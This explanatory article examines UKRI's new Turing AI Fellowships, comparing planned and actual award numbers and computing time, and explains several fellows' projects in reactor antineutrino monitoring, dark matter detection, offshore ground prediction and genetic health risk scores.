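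UKRI also wrote that it did not intend to fund several fellows in the same area. Yet Thiago Sogo Bezerra and Jocelyn Monroe both work in particle physics and need to pick out very rare events from a detector's data. If both hold Pioneer Fellowships, UKRI either defined "area" narrowly or relaxed its intention when it decided to fund more people. The narrow definition would be defensible, because neutrinos and dark matter are different subjects.

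To find other sources of funding, UKRI also reserved the right to share applications that passed the first stage with selected philanthropic organisations, unless the applicant objected. A good project that missed out on a fellowship could in principle find another funder this way.

### Planned and actual awards

| | Global | Pioneer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows planned (at most) | 5 | 12 | 17 |
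| Fellows named | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Fund advertised | £24.5 million | £22 million | £46.5 million |
| Maximum grants for the planned number | £22.5 million | £21 million | £43.5 million |
| Maximum grants for the actual number | £13.5 million | £29.75 million | £43.25 million |

The change in numbers hardly affected the maximum cost. UKRI had advertised a total fund of £24.5 million for the Global scheme, enough for five awards at the £4.5 million limit. Funding two fewer Global Fellows freed up to £9 million, while the five extra Pioneer Fellows could cost up to £1.75 million each, or £8.75 million in total.

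The £39 million or more that UKRI announced allows a rough estimate of the average awards. If all three Global Fellows received £4.5 million, about £25.5 million would be left for the Pioneers, or £1.5 million each. If every Pioneer instead received the full £1.75 million, about £9.25 million would be left for the Global Fellows, or £3.1 million each. Assuming that the £39 million consists only of grants to the fellows, the average award should therefore be between £1.5 million and £1.75 million for Pioneers and between £3.1 million and £4.5 million for Global Fellows.

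On that assumption, the Pioneers received at least £3.5 million more than the £22 million UKRI had advertised for them. The extra money need not have come from the Global scheme. The £25.2 million the government set aside in June 2025 would cover nearly all of the lower estimate.

It is unclear why UKRI changed the mix. There may have been a shortage of strong candidates from abroad or a surplus of strong ones at home, or some winners may have turned down a Global Fellowship. The reason cannot be determined from the figures alone, though the number of applications would help. With a limit of two per host, 20 eligible universities could have submitted at most 40 Global applications, but UKRI told hosts not to feel obliged to use both places. UKRI said that the Pioneer results would appear on EPSRC's web page for competition outcomes.

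### Computing time

The new numbers also change how much computing each fellow can expect. Both groups can use the AI Research Resource. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* describes it as a suite of advanced supercomputers, with sites in Cambridge and Bristol and more planned. UKRI measures the time in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which researchers usually train AI models.

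UKRI reserved up to 6 million GPU hours for the Pioneers, or 500,000 for each of the 12 it had planned, enough to run 19 GPUs day and night for three years. Divided equally among 17 fellows, the total comes to about 353,000 hours each, or 13 GPUs. UKRI reserved up to 5 million hours for the Global Fellows. With three of them instead of five, an equal share rises from 1 million hours to about 1.7 million. These figures will be out of date if UKRI has since changed the totals.

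Few fellows are likely to use an equal share, because some projects will need little computing and UKRI can pass their unused hours to others in the same group. UKRI reviews the allocations every year and can withdraw time that fellows leave unused for long. The government can interrupt research on the machines during a national crisis, but it promises notice where this disrupts the fellows' work.

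UKRI has confirmed computing time for the Global Fellows only until 31 March 2030, but a five-year project that starts in February 2027 will run until early 2032. Fellows can apply for more time through other competitions or pay for it from their grants. Anyone planning to train large models in a project's last two years would still be taking a risk.

### The three Global Fellows

Under UKRI's rules, all three Global Fellows must have been based outside the UK since at least 12 March 2024, and each must have a British host with £25 million of AI research. They had until February 2027 to arrive, so some may still have been living abroad when UKRI announced their awards.

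One of them could be the second Oxford academic in the new group. Oxford's record with the World-Leading Fellowships suggests that it met the funding threshold, but not that its second award is a Global one.

UKRI expects a Global Fellow to lead a skilled team, possibly from several disciplines, and to keep in touch with the people who might use the research. It did not require companies to contribute money, although partners had promised large sums to the first World-Leading Fellows. Any doctoral students must have research questions separate from the fellow's main objectives, so that the project does not depend on the students' work. A fellow who takes students must also budget for the equivalent of at least two full-time postdoctoral researchers to support them.

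The AI problems the three will work on should become easy to look up. Applicants wrote a plain-English summary of up to 550 words, which UKRI usually makes public, and UKRI lists successful applicants on Gateway to Research, its online database of grants. The fellows must also call the award a "Turing AI Global Fellowship", which will help distinguish them from the Pioneers.

### Shared events and reporting

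The 20 fellows join a group of all past, current and future Turing AI Fellows. They must attend events including coffee mornings and showcases, which UKRI hopes will help AI spread between disciplines. For example, a historian trying to read old handwriting might learn from a physicist who has the same trouble with faint signals. After their awards end, Pioneer Fellows become alumni and continue to promote AI in their fields.

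UKRI expected the Alan Turing Institute to support these activities, but only "subject to renewal", and it is unclear whether that renewal has happened. According to Computer Weekly, the Institute's narrower programme centred on national security and AI for government by January 2026, so events for historians and protein scientists do not obviously fit into it.

The Institute was still operating and hiring in the autumn. *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, an Alan Turing Institute job advertisement from 23 October 2026, offers a permanent post in its fundamental research directorate at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. On the day of UKRI's announcement, Indaco linked the words "Turing AI Fellows" to the Institute's web page about them. The link suggests a continuing connection but is weak evidence of who will organise the events. If the Institute withdraws, UKRI could choose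 another organiser, because the fellows must attend whatever the organisers arrange.

Besides the updates every six months, the fellows must write an annual report on their progress and spending and a final report on what they achieved. They must also complete Researchfish, an online system in which researchers record publications and other results of their grants. UKRI plans to review the Global scheme halfway through and evaluate it at the end. For the Pioneers, whose awards are shorter, UKRI plans only the final evaluation but can review individual projects earlier if it needs to.

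UKRI can suspend payments to Global Fellows if their reports are late or inadequate, and it can cut or end their grants after a poor review. Global Fellows must also tell UKRI immediately if their spending differs from the yearly plan by more than 5%. For a grant of £4.5 million spread evenly over five years, 5% of a year's spending is £45,000, so a Fellow who hires one researcher a few months late might have to report it.

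## Projects in nuclear monitoring, dark matter and clean energy

Bezerra, Monroe and Buckley are the three named fellows who work in the physical sciences and engineering. UKRI described each project in one sentence. Bezerra's earlier talks and papers give a fairly clear idea of what that project will involve, but the likely methods for Monroe and Buckley are guesses based on how people in their fields work. The 14 fellows missing from the table above probably include more physical scientists, since three of the five fields UKRI singled out are physical sciences.

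### Antineutrinos and reactor power

Thiago Sogo Bezerra plans to combine AI with a new kind of detector to measure neutrinos better. Neutrinos are extremely light particles with no electric charge, and a nuclear reactor produces their antimatter counterparts, antineutrinos, in enormous numbers. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, the fragments contain too many neutrons to be stable. Each time a neutron in a fragment turns into a proton, the fragment emits an electron and an antineutrino. One fission leads to about six antineutrinos on average.

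Each fission also releases a nearly fixed amount of heat, so the number of antineutrinos rises and falls with the reactor's thermal power. Antineutrinos interact only through gravity and the weak nuclear force, and nearly all would pass through the Earth without hitting anything. An operator could not block them with concrete or lead, or imitate them without running another reactor.

An antineutrino detector outside a reactor building could directly measure how the reactor has been running, which could help the inspectors who check that countries do not divert plutonium to weapons. A reactor makes plutonium as it runs, because some of the uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency rely mainly on operators' records, cameras, seals and counts of fuel assemblies. These methods show whether someone has moved the fuel, but they do not directly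 measure the reactor's operation.

The standard way to catch an antineutrino is inverse beta decay. An antineutrino with enough energy hits a proton, usually the nucleus of a hydrogen atom, and the two become a positron and a neutron:

ν̄ₑ + p → e⁺ + n

A scintillator is a material that gives off light when charged particles cross it. In a scintillator, the positron, which is the electron's antiparticle, makes a flash almost at once as it slows down and annihilates with an electron. The neutron drifts until a nucleus captures it, typically tens to hundreds of microseconds later, producing another flash. Physicists look for the pair because random radioactivity often makes single flashes but seldom two so close together in place and time. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan discovered the neutrino in 1956 with a liquid scintillator.

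### Expected events in a one-tonne detector

Bezerra has worked on a detector meant for the Chooz power station in northern France. *Looping Around Neutrino Charge Radius at Ultra-Near Reactor Experiments* (2024) gives the thermal power of one Chooz core as 4.25 gigawatts and puts the detector about 35 metres from it. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so each second the core undergoes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ fissions and emits about 8 × 10²⁰ antineutrinos. This agrees with the round figure of 10²¹ that Bezerra gave at a conference in Marseille (*CLOUD*, 2025).

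At 35 metres, the antineutrinos have spread over a sphere of about 15,400 square metres, so about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ cross each square metre every second. A tonne of scintillator contains roughly 7.2 × 10²⁸ hydrogen nuclei. Averaged over all the antineutrinos, most of which have too little energy to react, each nucleus presents a target area of about 10⁻⁴⁷ square metres. Multiplying the three numbers gives the rate:

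5.2 × 10¹⁶ × 7.2 × 10²⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁷ ≈ 0.037 per second

That is one reaction every 27 seconds, or about 3,200 a day.

Bezerra expected to select more than 10,000 events a day with 5 to 10 tonnes, which is at least 1,000 to 2,000 per tonne. The estimate above is higher because it counts every reaction, while a real detector misses some near its edges and physicists discard others that look doubtful.

A random count of N typically varies by about √N, so a daily count of 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1%. The detector could therefore show a change in power of a few per cent within a day.

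### Why such detectors are usually underground

The main difficulty is cosmic rays, which produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron. About 10,000 muons cross each square metre of ground every minute. The planned detector is about 1.8 metres across. If it covers 2.5 square metres of ground, about 36 million muons will cross it every day, thousands for each antineutrino it records. Most are easy to recognise, but some knock fast neutrons out of nearby atoms. A fast neutron can imitate the paired signal, producing one flash when it strikes a proton and another when a nucleus captures it. Other muons create unstable nuclei that emit an electron and a neutron together.

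Physicists usually deal with this by putting their detectors underground. Double Chooz, an earlier experiment at the same power station, had one laboratory 400 metres from the reactors and another about a kilometre away, and surrounded its detectors with extra layers to catch particles from outside. In *LiquidO* (2025), a seminar at King's College London, Bezerra estimated that filling all the available space with target material could give physicists ten times as much of it.

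They would not need many of these defences if they could identify the positron. In a transparent scintillator, light from a positron looks much like light from an electron or a gamma ray. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by how the flash fades, but Bezerra put the efficiency of that method below 50%. Others have divided the scintillator into many small cells to record each event in more detail, but this makes the detector more expensive and adds material that records nothing.

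Physicists can already measure reactor antineutrinos at close range. *Elastic neutrino-electron scattering perspectives at nuclear reactors* (2026) describes a solid scintillator detector in Udomlya, Russia, that can sit right next to a reactor core, and another in Guangdong, China, that was still being commissioned. The Russian detector stands beneath the reactor, which shelters it from cosmic rays. A detector that worked in an ordinary building at ground level would make it much easier to monitor many reactors.

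### An opaque detector

Bezerra's "novel detector technology" is almost certainly LiquidO, which uses a cloudy scintillator instead of a clear one. Bezerra co-authored *Neutrino physics with an opaque detector* (Cabrera, Abusleme and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the idea, and presented it at a workshop covered in *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023* (2024).

Light in a cloudy liquid changes direction so often that it stays close to where it started. The liquid has to scatter light without absorbing much of it, or the light would be lost. Thin optical fibres, about a centimetre apart in one simple design, run through the liquid and carry nearby light to sensors at their ends. The pattern of lit fibres forms a picture of the event. A positron makes a bright spot where it stops, with fainter spots around it from the two gamma rays it produces when it annihilates.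 An electron makes only the bright spot, and a gamma ray usually leaves scattered spots without a bright centre.

The first opaque liquid scintillator was a mixture of ordinary scintillator and paraffin wax. It is transparent above about 36°C and becomes an opaque solid at room temperature, so researchers can test the same material in both states. *LiquidO Opaque Scintillator Detectors and the Physics Opportunities* (Hartnell, 2026) describes several small detectors that have used the approach.

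| Detector | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MINI-LiquidO, Bordeaux | 10 litres, 64 fibres | Light from an electron beam stayed close to where the electrons entered when the mixture was cold and opaque |
| Sussex Cube | 27 cubic centimetres, 64 fibres | Located muons to within 0.45 mm, against a calculated 0.92 mm for a transparent detector divided into cells of the same spacing |
| Sussex Tile | 256 fibres | Recorded 2,123 candidate muon decays, of which about 10 were expected to be false |

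The Tile's measurement is the closest to what a reactor monitor has to do. Some muons stop in the detector and decay into an electron about two microseconds later, which also gives a pair of flashes. Hartnell measured an average muon lifetime of 2.16 ± 0.04 microseconds, close to the accepted 2.2. But these electrons carry up to about ten times as much energy as a typical reactor positron, so they are easier to find. The results in the table also do not show that LiquidO can tell positrons from electrons, and this ability is the main reason for using it at a reactor. A larger prototype under construction will be used to explore this, according to *LiquidO* (2025), a conference paper on the Bordeaux tests.

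The full-scale detector, CLOUD, would contain up to 10 tonnes of opaque scintillator and about 10,000 fibres. By June 2026 the collaboration included 21 institutions in 11 countries, among them EDF, the French company that runs Chooz. King's was not yet a member, and Bezerra had been at the University of Sussex the year before. The experiment grew out of a project on industrial reactor innovation funded by UKRI and the European Innovation Council, according to *CLOUD* (Navas Nicolas, 2024). UKRI had therefore invested in this technology before it chose Bezerra.

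Bezerra wanted CLOUD to record about 100 real events for each false one, roughly three times the best existing ratio, and to measure the flow of antineutrinos to within 1%. The detector's exact site may still change. *Review of Hybrid and Opaque Scintillator Technologies* (2026) places it 25 to 30 metres from the reactor core instead of 35, which would raise the count by about a third at 30 metres and roughly double it at 25.

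The schedule is a bigger uncertainty. In July 2025 Bezerra described the first phase as approved and funded, and the collaboration had planned to work on reactor monitoring from 2025 to 2028. But the *Review of Hybrid and Opaque Scintillator Technologies*, from September 2026, still described the detector's operation in the future tense. A full-time Pioneer Fellowship lasts only until the autumn of 2029, so if construction slips, Bezerra may have to do much of the work with prototypes and simulations.

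### What AI could add to the measurement

Neural networks suit the pictures from an opaque detector because they are good at recognising patterns across thousands of sensors. Bezerra could train one on simulated positrons, electrons and gamma rays to tell them apart, then use it to pick out antineutrino events and estimate their energy. A conventional program would have to reduce each event to a few measurements, such as total brightness and width, losing some of the detail that the fibres provide.

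Neural networks have already worked well in neutrino physics. Francis Halzen won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on IceCube, an observatory with 5,484 light sensors in the Antarctic ice. He proposed using AI to analyse data from a physics experiment as early as 1991, according to The Brussels Times' *'I'm Belgian, I wanted to win the Tour'* (2026). In Boursorama's *Le prix Nobel de physique, un pionnier de l'IA* (2026), Halzen said that physicists began to make out the Milky Way in IceCube's data only when they used neural networks and machine learning.

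The main risk is that the simulations are wrong. If real light scatters slightly differently from simulated light, or some of the fibres deteriorate, a network may make mistakes that never appeared in its training. Bezerra can check for this by placing radioactive sources with known emissions in the detector. Another test is possible when one of the two Chooz cores shuts down for refuelling, because the number of antineutrino events should fall by a predictable amount while the cosmic-ray background stays the same. If the network mistook background for signal, the measured fall would be too small.

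The project would succeed if the detector tracked EDF's readings of thermal power to within about 1%, ideally without the analysts seeing those readings beforehand. To show that AI was responsible, Bezerra would also have to compare it with a good conventional program on the same data. If both did equally well, the success would be due mostly to the opaque scintillator.

### What a reactor monitor can and cannot reveal

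A nearby antineutrino detector can show when a reactor is on and how much power it produces. It can also track the buildup of plutonium in the fuel, because plutonium-239 produces about a third fewer detectable antineutrinos per fission than uranium-235. At constant power, the count therefore falls by several per cent over a typical fuel cycle, enough for a detector with 1% precision to follow.

However, a 3% fall in the antineutrino count could mean either more plutonium or less power. To tell which, inspectors would need a separate measurement of power, which usually comes from the operator, or a precise measurement of the antineutrinos' energies, which differ slightly between uranium and plutonium. They would also learn very little from a detector about fuel that has left the reactor, because spent fuel emits far fewer antineutrinos with enough energy to react.

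UKRI also mentioned safety, where a detector like this would be useful as an independent check on the instruments inside a reactor. It would be of little use in an emergency, because those instruments respond in a fraction of a second, while even 10,000 events a day is only about seven a minute.

Sceptics doubt that inspectors need antineutrino detectors. The fuel in a reactor like those at Chooz consists of large, numbered assemblies inside a closed steel vessel. Inspectors can already track this fuel with seals, cameras and counts of the assemblies. Adding a 10-tonne detector with thousands of fibres would be expensive. Physicists had held 16 workshops on applied antineutrino physics by 2023, but inspectors still do not routinely use antineutrinos.

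Finding secret reactors is much harder still, because the count falls with the square of the distance. At one kilometre from a Chooz core, a tonne of scintillator would record about four reactions a day. At 100 kilometres, it would record one about every seven years. A small reactor built to make plutonium might produce only 50 megawatts, and at that distance the detector would record one reaction about every 600 years. Physicists can make detectors thousands of times heavier, but these are underground laboratories that no country could install discreetly near a suspected site.

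The case for monitoring is probably strongest for new kinds of reactor. Some designs dissolve their fuel in molten salt or use hundreds of thousands of small fuel pebbles, so inspectors cannot count fuel assemblies. Many of these reactors would also be small, which weakens the signal. At 35 metres from a 150-megawatt reactor, a tonne of scintillator would record about 110 reactions a day and would need months to reach the precision that CLOUD should reach in a day. Reducing the background would matter even more at these small reactors, so AI might help most there.

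### Dark matter and false alarms

Jocelyn Monroe is looking for much rarer events. A detector at Chooz should record thousands of real events a day, but a dark matter detector might record one in a year or none at all. Galaxies move as if the universe contained about five times as much invisible matter as ordinary matter, and physicists call this invisible matter dark matter. If it consists of particles, they should be passing through the Earth all the time, and very occasionally one might hit the nucleus of an atom.

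Many experiments look for such a collision in a tank of very pure liquid argon or xenon. The struck nucleus would recoil and make the liquid flash faintly, which light sensors around the tank would record. Monroe has worked on DEAP-3600, which holds about three tonnes of liquid argon two kilometres underground in Canada. UKRI does not name a detector in its description of the fellowship.

The rock above stops most cosmic rays, but the detector itself is slightly radioactive. Argon from the air includes a radioactive form, argon-39. In each kilogram, about one of these atoms decays every second, so a tonne produces a billion decays in less than 12 days. Argon from some underground gas wells contains over a thousand times less argon-39, which greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it.

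Physicists separate most of these decays from possible signals by timing the light. When a nucleus recoils in argon, most of the light comes out within a small fraction of a microsecond. An electron from a radioactive decay produces more of its light later, over a microsecond or longer. The difference is less clear in faint flashes, which contain few photons and are the kind dark matter would be most likely to make. A neural network could combine the timing with the position of the flash and the pattern of light across the sensors.

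Even an excellent classifier, a program that sorts events into signal and background, would struggle with numbers like these. Suppose it wrongly accepts one background event in a million. Over a billion background events it would produce

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 false alarms.

If the data also contained one true dark matter event and the classifier found it, only one alarm in 1,001 would be real. The classifier would still be right 99.9999% of the time. (A program that labelled every event as background would be right even more often, and would be useless.)

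Physicists also could not spot the true event by counting. The number of false alarms would vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so one more would not stand out. They usually claim a discovery only when an excess is about five times the expected variation, which here would take about 160 true events. For a single event to be persuasive, the expected number of false alarms has to be well below one. Reducing it to 0.1 would mean accepting only one background event in ten billion.

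It is also hard to prove that a classifier makes no more than one error in ten billion events. If it makes no mistakes in N tests, physicists can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/N, so they would need about 30 billion test events. They could simulate the events, but a simulation does not include faults that nobody has thought of.

Combining different checks reduces false alarms. If a second check wrongly accepted one in 10,000 of the events that passed the first, the 1,000 false alarms would fall to 0.1. But this works only if the checks fail for different reasons. Two neural networks trained on the same simulation would probably both learn its errors, so if one wrongly accepted an odd event, the other might well do the same.

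### What "trustworthy" would have to mean

UKRI expects Monroe's project to produce more trustworthy AI, which requires calibrated uncertainty. If a classifier gives each of many events a 10% chance of being real, about 10% of them should turn out to be real. Researchers often train classifiers on equal numbers of signal and background events, which makes the predicted probabilities badly wrong when signals are rare.

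Suppose a classifier trained in this way gives an event a 99.9% chance of being dark matter. Its odds of 999 to 1 are correct if half of all events are signals. If only one event in a billion is a signal, the odds become

999 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. The score is still useful for ranking events, but anyone who read it as a probability would be wrong by a factor of about a million. The correction also depends on how common dark matter events are, which nobody knows. Physicists therefore usually estimate how many background events should pass their tests and ask whether the actual number is surprisingly high.

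The classifier must also handle unfamiliar data sensibly. A neural network will classify even an event unlike anything in its training, such as a burst of light from a failing sensor, often with high confidence. In most uses of AI, it is safe to reject such an event or ask a person to look at it. Rejection is risky here because dark matter is also unfamiliar. Physicists have no real example to train on, so they use simulations and neutrons, which also make nuclei recoil. A classifier that rejected every unfamiliar event could discard a dark matter signal. Monroe would probably do better to have it set these events aside for people to examine, provided there were few enough of them.

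A neutron that hits a single nucleus can produce the same flash as a dark matter particle, and no AI classifier can separate events whose data are identical. Physicists therefore have to keep neutrons out with shielding and pure materials, and estimate how many still get in.

Others besides Monroe are working on this. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a review of how to verify AI before the next breakthrough in fundamental physics, acknowledges a wider initiative called VE-RaiPHY. Physicists regard checking the AI as a research problem of its own, which suggests that others would use Monroe's results even if they came from a single detector.

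Monroe could succeed without finding dark matter. Colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data, as some dark matter experiments have done, and count how many the classifier found. They could also compare the number of false alarms with the expected number. If the classifier found more of the fake signals than existing methods, with no more false alarms, the same detector could search for rarer collisions at little extra cost.

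The methods could be useful wherever people search for something rare. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, it will produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. Banks looking for fraud and engineers looking for early signs of machine failure have similar problems. But Monroe's ways of measuring very small error rates may be harder to transfer than the classifiers, because hospitals can't generate millions of test cases as physicists can with a radioactive source.

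### Ground conditions for offshore wind

Unlike Bezerra and Monroe, Roisin Buckley faces a shortage of data, because people who build on the seabed usually have too few measurements. Buckley aims to develop AI tools that improve understanding of conditions underground and under the sea. Downie reported that the tools should reduce costs, uncertainty and delays in major infrastructure projects, particularly offshore renewable energy.

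Developers of an offshore wind farm first survey the site from ships. Sonar maps the surface of the seabed, and stronger pulses of sound travel into the ground and reflect off the boundaries between layers. The echoes give a good, continuous picture of the layers' shape along each line the ship follows, but they show much less about how strong the soil is.

Engineers measure the soil's strength by pushing a steel cone into the seabed at about two centimetres a second and recording the resistance. They also drill boreholes and test samples in a laboratory. Both methods give detailed information about one spot, but they need specialised ships and reasonable weather, so developers cannot afford to test everywhere. Turbines often stand a kilometre or more apart, and the soil can change greatly over that distance. An old river channel filled with soft mud could lie between two boreholes drilled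 in firm sand.

Many turbines stand on monopiles, steel tubes several metres wide that a large hammer drives tens of metres into the seabed. If engineers are unsure about the soil, they design for ground weaker than they expect, which usually means paying for a longer or thicker tube. If a pile meets an unexpected boulder or hard layer, it may stop before it is deep enough, and an expensive ship has to wait while engineers decide what to do. Developers face this design problem for every turbine, so a small saving on each foundation can add up over a wind farm.

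Engineers already have a standard way to predict soil between boreholes, called kriging or Gaussian process regression. It assumes that nearby places tend to be alike and that the likeness fades with distance. Suppose the soil at a site has an average strength of 120 kilopascals (a unit of pressure) and typically varies by 30. Boreholes a kilometre apart give strengths of 100 and 130, and an engineer wants to know the strength halfway between them. If the correlation is 0.5 between the midpoint and each borehole and 0.25 between the boreholes, the method gives each borehole a weight of 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The prediction is then

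120 + 0.4 × (100 − 120) + 0.4 × (130 − 120) = 116 kilopascals,

with an uncertainty of 30 × √(1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 23 kilopascals.

The two boreholes have reduced the uncertainty only from 30 to 23. An engineer who wanted to be 95% sure that the soil was strong enough would design for about 78 kilopascals, even though the best estimate was 116. If better predictions halved the uncertainty to about 12, the engineer could design for 96 instead. For a pile held in place mainly by friction along its sides, that would allow a length about a fifth shorter. (The numbers are invented, and a real monopile also has to resist wind and waves pushing it sideways.)

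AI could reduce the uncertainty by making better use of the echoes. A neural network can learn how a ship's echoes relate to cone test readings at places where both were recorded, then use the echoes to estimate the readings along the rest of the ship's path. Kriging can also combine different kinds of data, but a neural network may find relationships that engineers did not know to include. UKRI's description does not specify a method, and Buckley may combine a neural network with a Gaussian process to get both good predictions and an estimate of their uncertainty.

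Training data will probably be the main constraint. A site might have thousands of kilometres of echoes but only a hundred or so cone tests, so a large network could easily memorise the tests instead of learning a general rule. A model trained on the sands of the southern North Sea could also fail on the boulder-strewn ground common off Scotland. As with Monroe's classifier, the model has to detect when the ground is unlike anything in its training data and report a larger uncertainty.

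Buckley can measure success more easily than Monroe, because engineers can check a prediction by drilling a hole. The fairest test would hide all the data from some boreholes, or from a whole site, and compare the model's predictions with what the engineers found. Hiding individual readings at random would make the model look better than it is, since soil a few centimetres away is usually almost the same. If the model gives ranges meant to contain the true strength 90% of the time, about 90% of the hidden measurements should fall inside them. The ranges also have to be narrower than those from kriging, because a model could pass the test by making them very wide.

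Savings would take longer to show, because several years can pass between the first survey of a wind farm and the installation of its foundations. A three-year fellowship may end before anyone uses Buckley's predictions in construction. Completed projects could provide earlier evidence. The Crown Estate, which leases most of the seabed around England, Wales and Northern Ireland, publishes surveys from offshore developments. Buckley could use the early surveys of a finished wind farm to predict where piles would be difficult to drive, then compare the predictions with the installation records if the developer shared them.

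## Projects in medicine, protein design and historical records

Michael Inouye, Jonathan Phillips and Neil Cummins all have trouble with their data, as Roisin Buckley does. Inouye has health records from hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom have European ancestry. Biologists such as Phillips have many protein structures but few measurements of how proteins move. Cummins has more than a million wills, in handwriting that computers have only recently begun to read well. The methods described here are mostly inferred from the three researchers' earlier work. The 14 fellows missing from the table above probably include others from these fields, since UKRI singled out medical research and engineering biology.

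### Health data and inherited risk

Inouye will apply AI to large-scale health data. UKRI said the new fellows' tools could lead to new therapies and revolutionise diagnosis, and it hopes for breakthroughs in areas including personalised medicine.

His award is very probably a Pioneer Fellowship, because someone already working at Cambridge would not normally meet the Global scheme's rule about living abroad. C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute* lists him in Cambridge's Department of Public Health and Primary Care as a Turing Fellow, the Institute's own title.

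Much of Inouye's research predicts heart disease from DNA, so the new project probably involves genetic risk. Doctors can prevent many heart attacks with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, but they have to decide whom to treat years in advance. They usually estimate a patient's ten-year risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other factors. Age matters so much that a 40-year-old with a high inherited risk usually appears to be at low risk.

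A polygenic score summarises that inherited risk in one number. People differ at millions of places in their DNA, and each difference, or variant, usually has a tiny effect on disease. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA of many people with and without the disease. They then multiply each variant's effect by the number of copies a person carries (none, one or two) and add up the results:

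score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here β is a variant's effect on the logarithm of the odds of disease, and x is the number of copies. The table shows a worked example of an invented score with three variants.

| Variant | Effect per copy | Copies carried | Contribution | Average contribution in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.08 | 1 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
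| Total | | | 0.17 | 0.07 |

This person scores 0.10 above average. Since e^0.10 is about 1.11, their odds of disease are about 11% higher than those of someone with an average score.

Real scores use far more variants. In 2018, Inouye and colleagues published a score for coronary heart disease that combined about 1.7 million. Each standard deviation multiplied the rate of disease by about 1.7, so people two standard deviations above average, who score higher than about 98% of the population, had nearly three times the rate of people with average scores. If someone with an average score has a 5% chance of developing heart disease in the next ten years, someone with a score that high has about a 14% chance, so most people with very high scores will not develop it in that time.

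### What a score adds to a check-up

Peter Donnelly, an Oxford statistician, is more enthusiastic about these scores. *Briti geenipioneer*, ERR Novaator's Estonian report on a talk he gave in Tartu, includes his comparison of the chance of falling ill by the age of 70 for the 3% of people at highest risk and the 3% at lowest risk.

| Disease | Highest 3% compared with lowest 3% |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 14 times |
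| Prostate cancer | 20 times |
| Alzheimer's disease | 26 times |
| Coronary heart disease in men | 29 times |
| Type 2 diabetes | 40 times |
| Parkinson's disease | 57 times |

These ratios are easy to misread. Even if a score multiplies risk by only 1.7 per standard deviation, people in the top 3% have about eleven times the risk of those in the bottom 3%, and the other 94% lie somewhere between. Donnelly also has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that sells such scores. The company's announcement of a test available across Great Britain (Genomics, 2025) described the scores as largely uncorrelated with family history and clinical risk factors. If so, they would give doctors new information, and the test combines them with clinical measurements.

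A better measure of a score's value is how much it improves on the ordinary check-up. In 2021 a team that included Inouye tested this in about 300,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using the C-index. This is roughly how often a model gives the higher risk to the person who falls ill first, and random guessing would give 0.5. The C-index was 0.710 with ordinary risk factors alone and 0.722 when polygenic scores were added.

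That small gain could still be worthwhile if doctors used the scores selectively. The team estimated that scoring everyone in Britain aged 40 to 75 would prevent one extra heart attack, stroke or similar event for about every 5,750 people tested. If doctors tested only people whose ordinary ten-year risk was between 5% and 10%, just below the level at which they usually offer statins, they would prevent one for about every 340 tested. This would prevent 7% more events than the ordinary check-up alone. These estimates come from a model that assumed doctors would offer statins according to the guidelines.

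### Scores outside the populations they came from

Most polygenic scores work best for people of European ancestry, because researchers built them mainly with data from Europeans. Many variants in a score help predict disease only because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that affects it, and how reliably the two occur together differs between populations.

Suppose a harmful variant has an effect of 0.10 and Europeans who carry the marker nearly always carry the variant, so researchers give the marker an effect of 0.09. In another population, people with the marker may carry the variant much less often, and the marker's true effect might be 0.03. The score would still add 0.09 for every copy of the marker. It would also miss harmful variants that are common in that population but too rare in Europe for researchers to have found. Alicia Martin and colleagues estimated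 in 2019 that scores for 17 traits were on average about four and a half times less accurate in people of African ancestry than in Europeans.

This is a serious problem for a health service that treats everyone, because a score could be accurate on average in Britain and still direct preventive treatment towards white patients who need it less than others. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, two British bodies that study the ethics of technology and medicine, advised the government against using AI-powered genomic prediction throughout the NHS. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace Institute warns NHS against deploying genomics AI*, they found that scientists disagree substantially about its accuracy and usefulness. Some scientists expect larger and more diverse datasets to solve the problems, while others think the problems are more fundamental. The two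 bodies also warned about privacy, since a person's DNA reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it.

Other countries are collecting their own data. The United Arab Emirates has built a reference genome from 50,000 samples, and in April Abu Dhabi opened a biobank linking biological samples to clinical and lifestyle information, according to Khaleej Times' *DNA is no fortune teller* (2026). Yulia Medvedeva, a computational biologist in Abu Dhabi, told the newspaper that companies' predictions are good overall but "not that good yet" for specific cases. More data of this kind would probably help patients of non-European ancestry more than a better algorithm trained on data from Europeans.

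### What AI could add to health records

A polygenic score is a simple sum, and researchers have had trouble beating it with neural networks that use DNA alone, because most known genetic effects roughly add up. AI is more useful for combining DNA with blood tests, scans and years of medical records, where the order and timing of events matter.

One example is Delphi, a model published in 2025 that predicts which disease a person is likely to get next and when. It treats a medical history much as a language model treats a sentence, with diagnoses in place of words. Researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it, without retraining, on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark. Ewan Birney, one of its senior authors, won a €1 million prize for this and related work. Lombardia Notizie reported in *A Ewan Birney (EMBL-EBI) il premio Lombardia è Ricerca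 2026* (2026) that 70% of the money will pay for a project with two institutes in Lombardy on early detection of people at risk of coronary artery disease. Inouye will therefore have strong competition but can also build on published methods.

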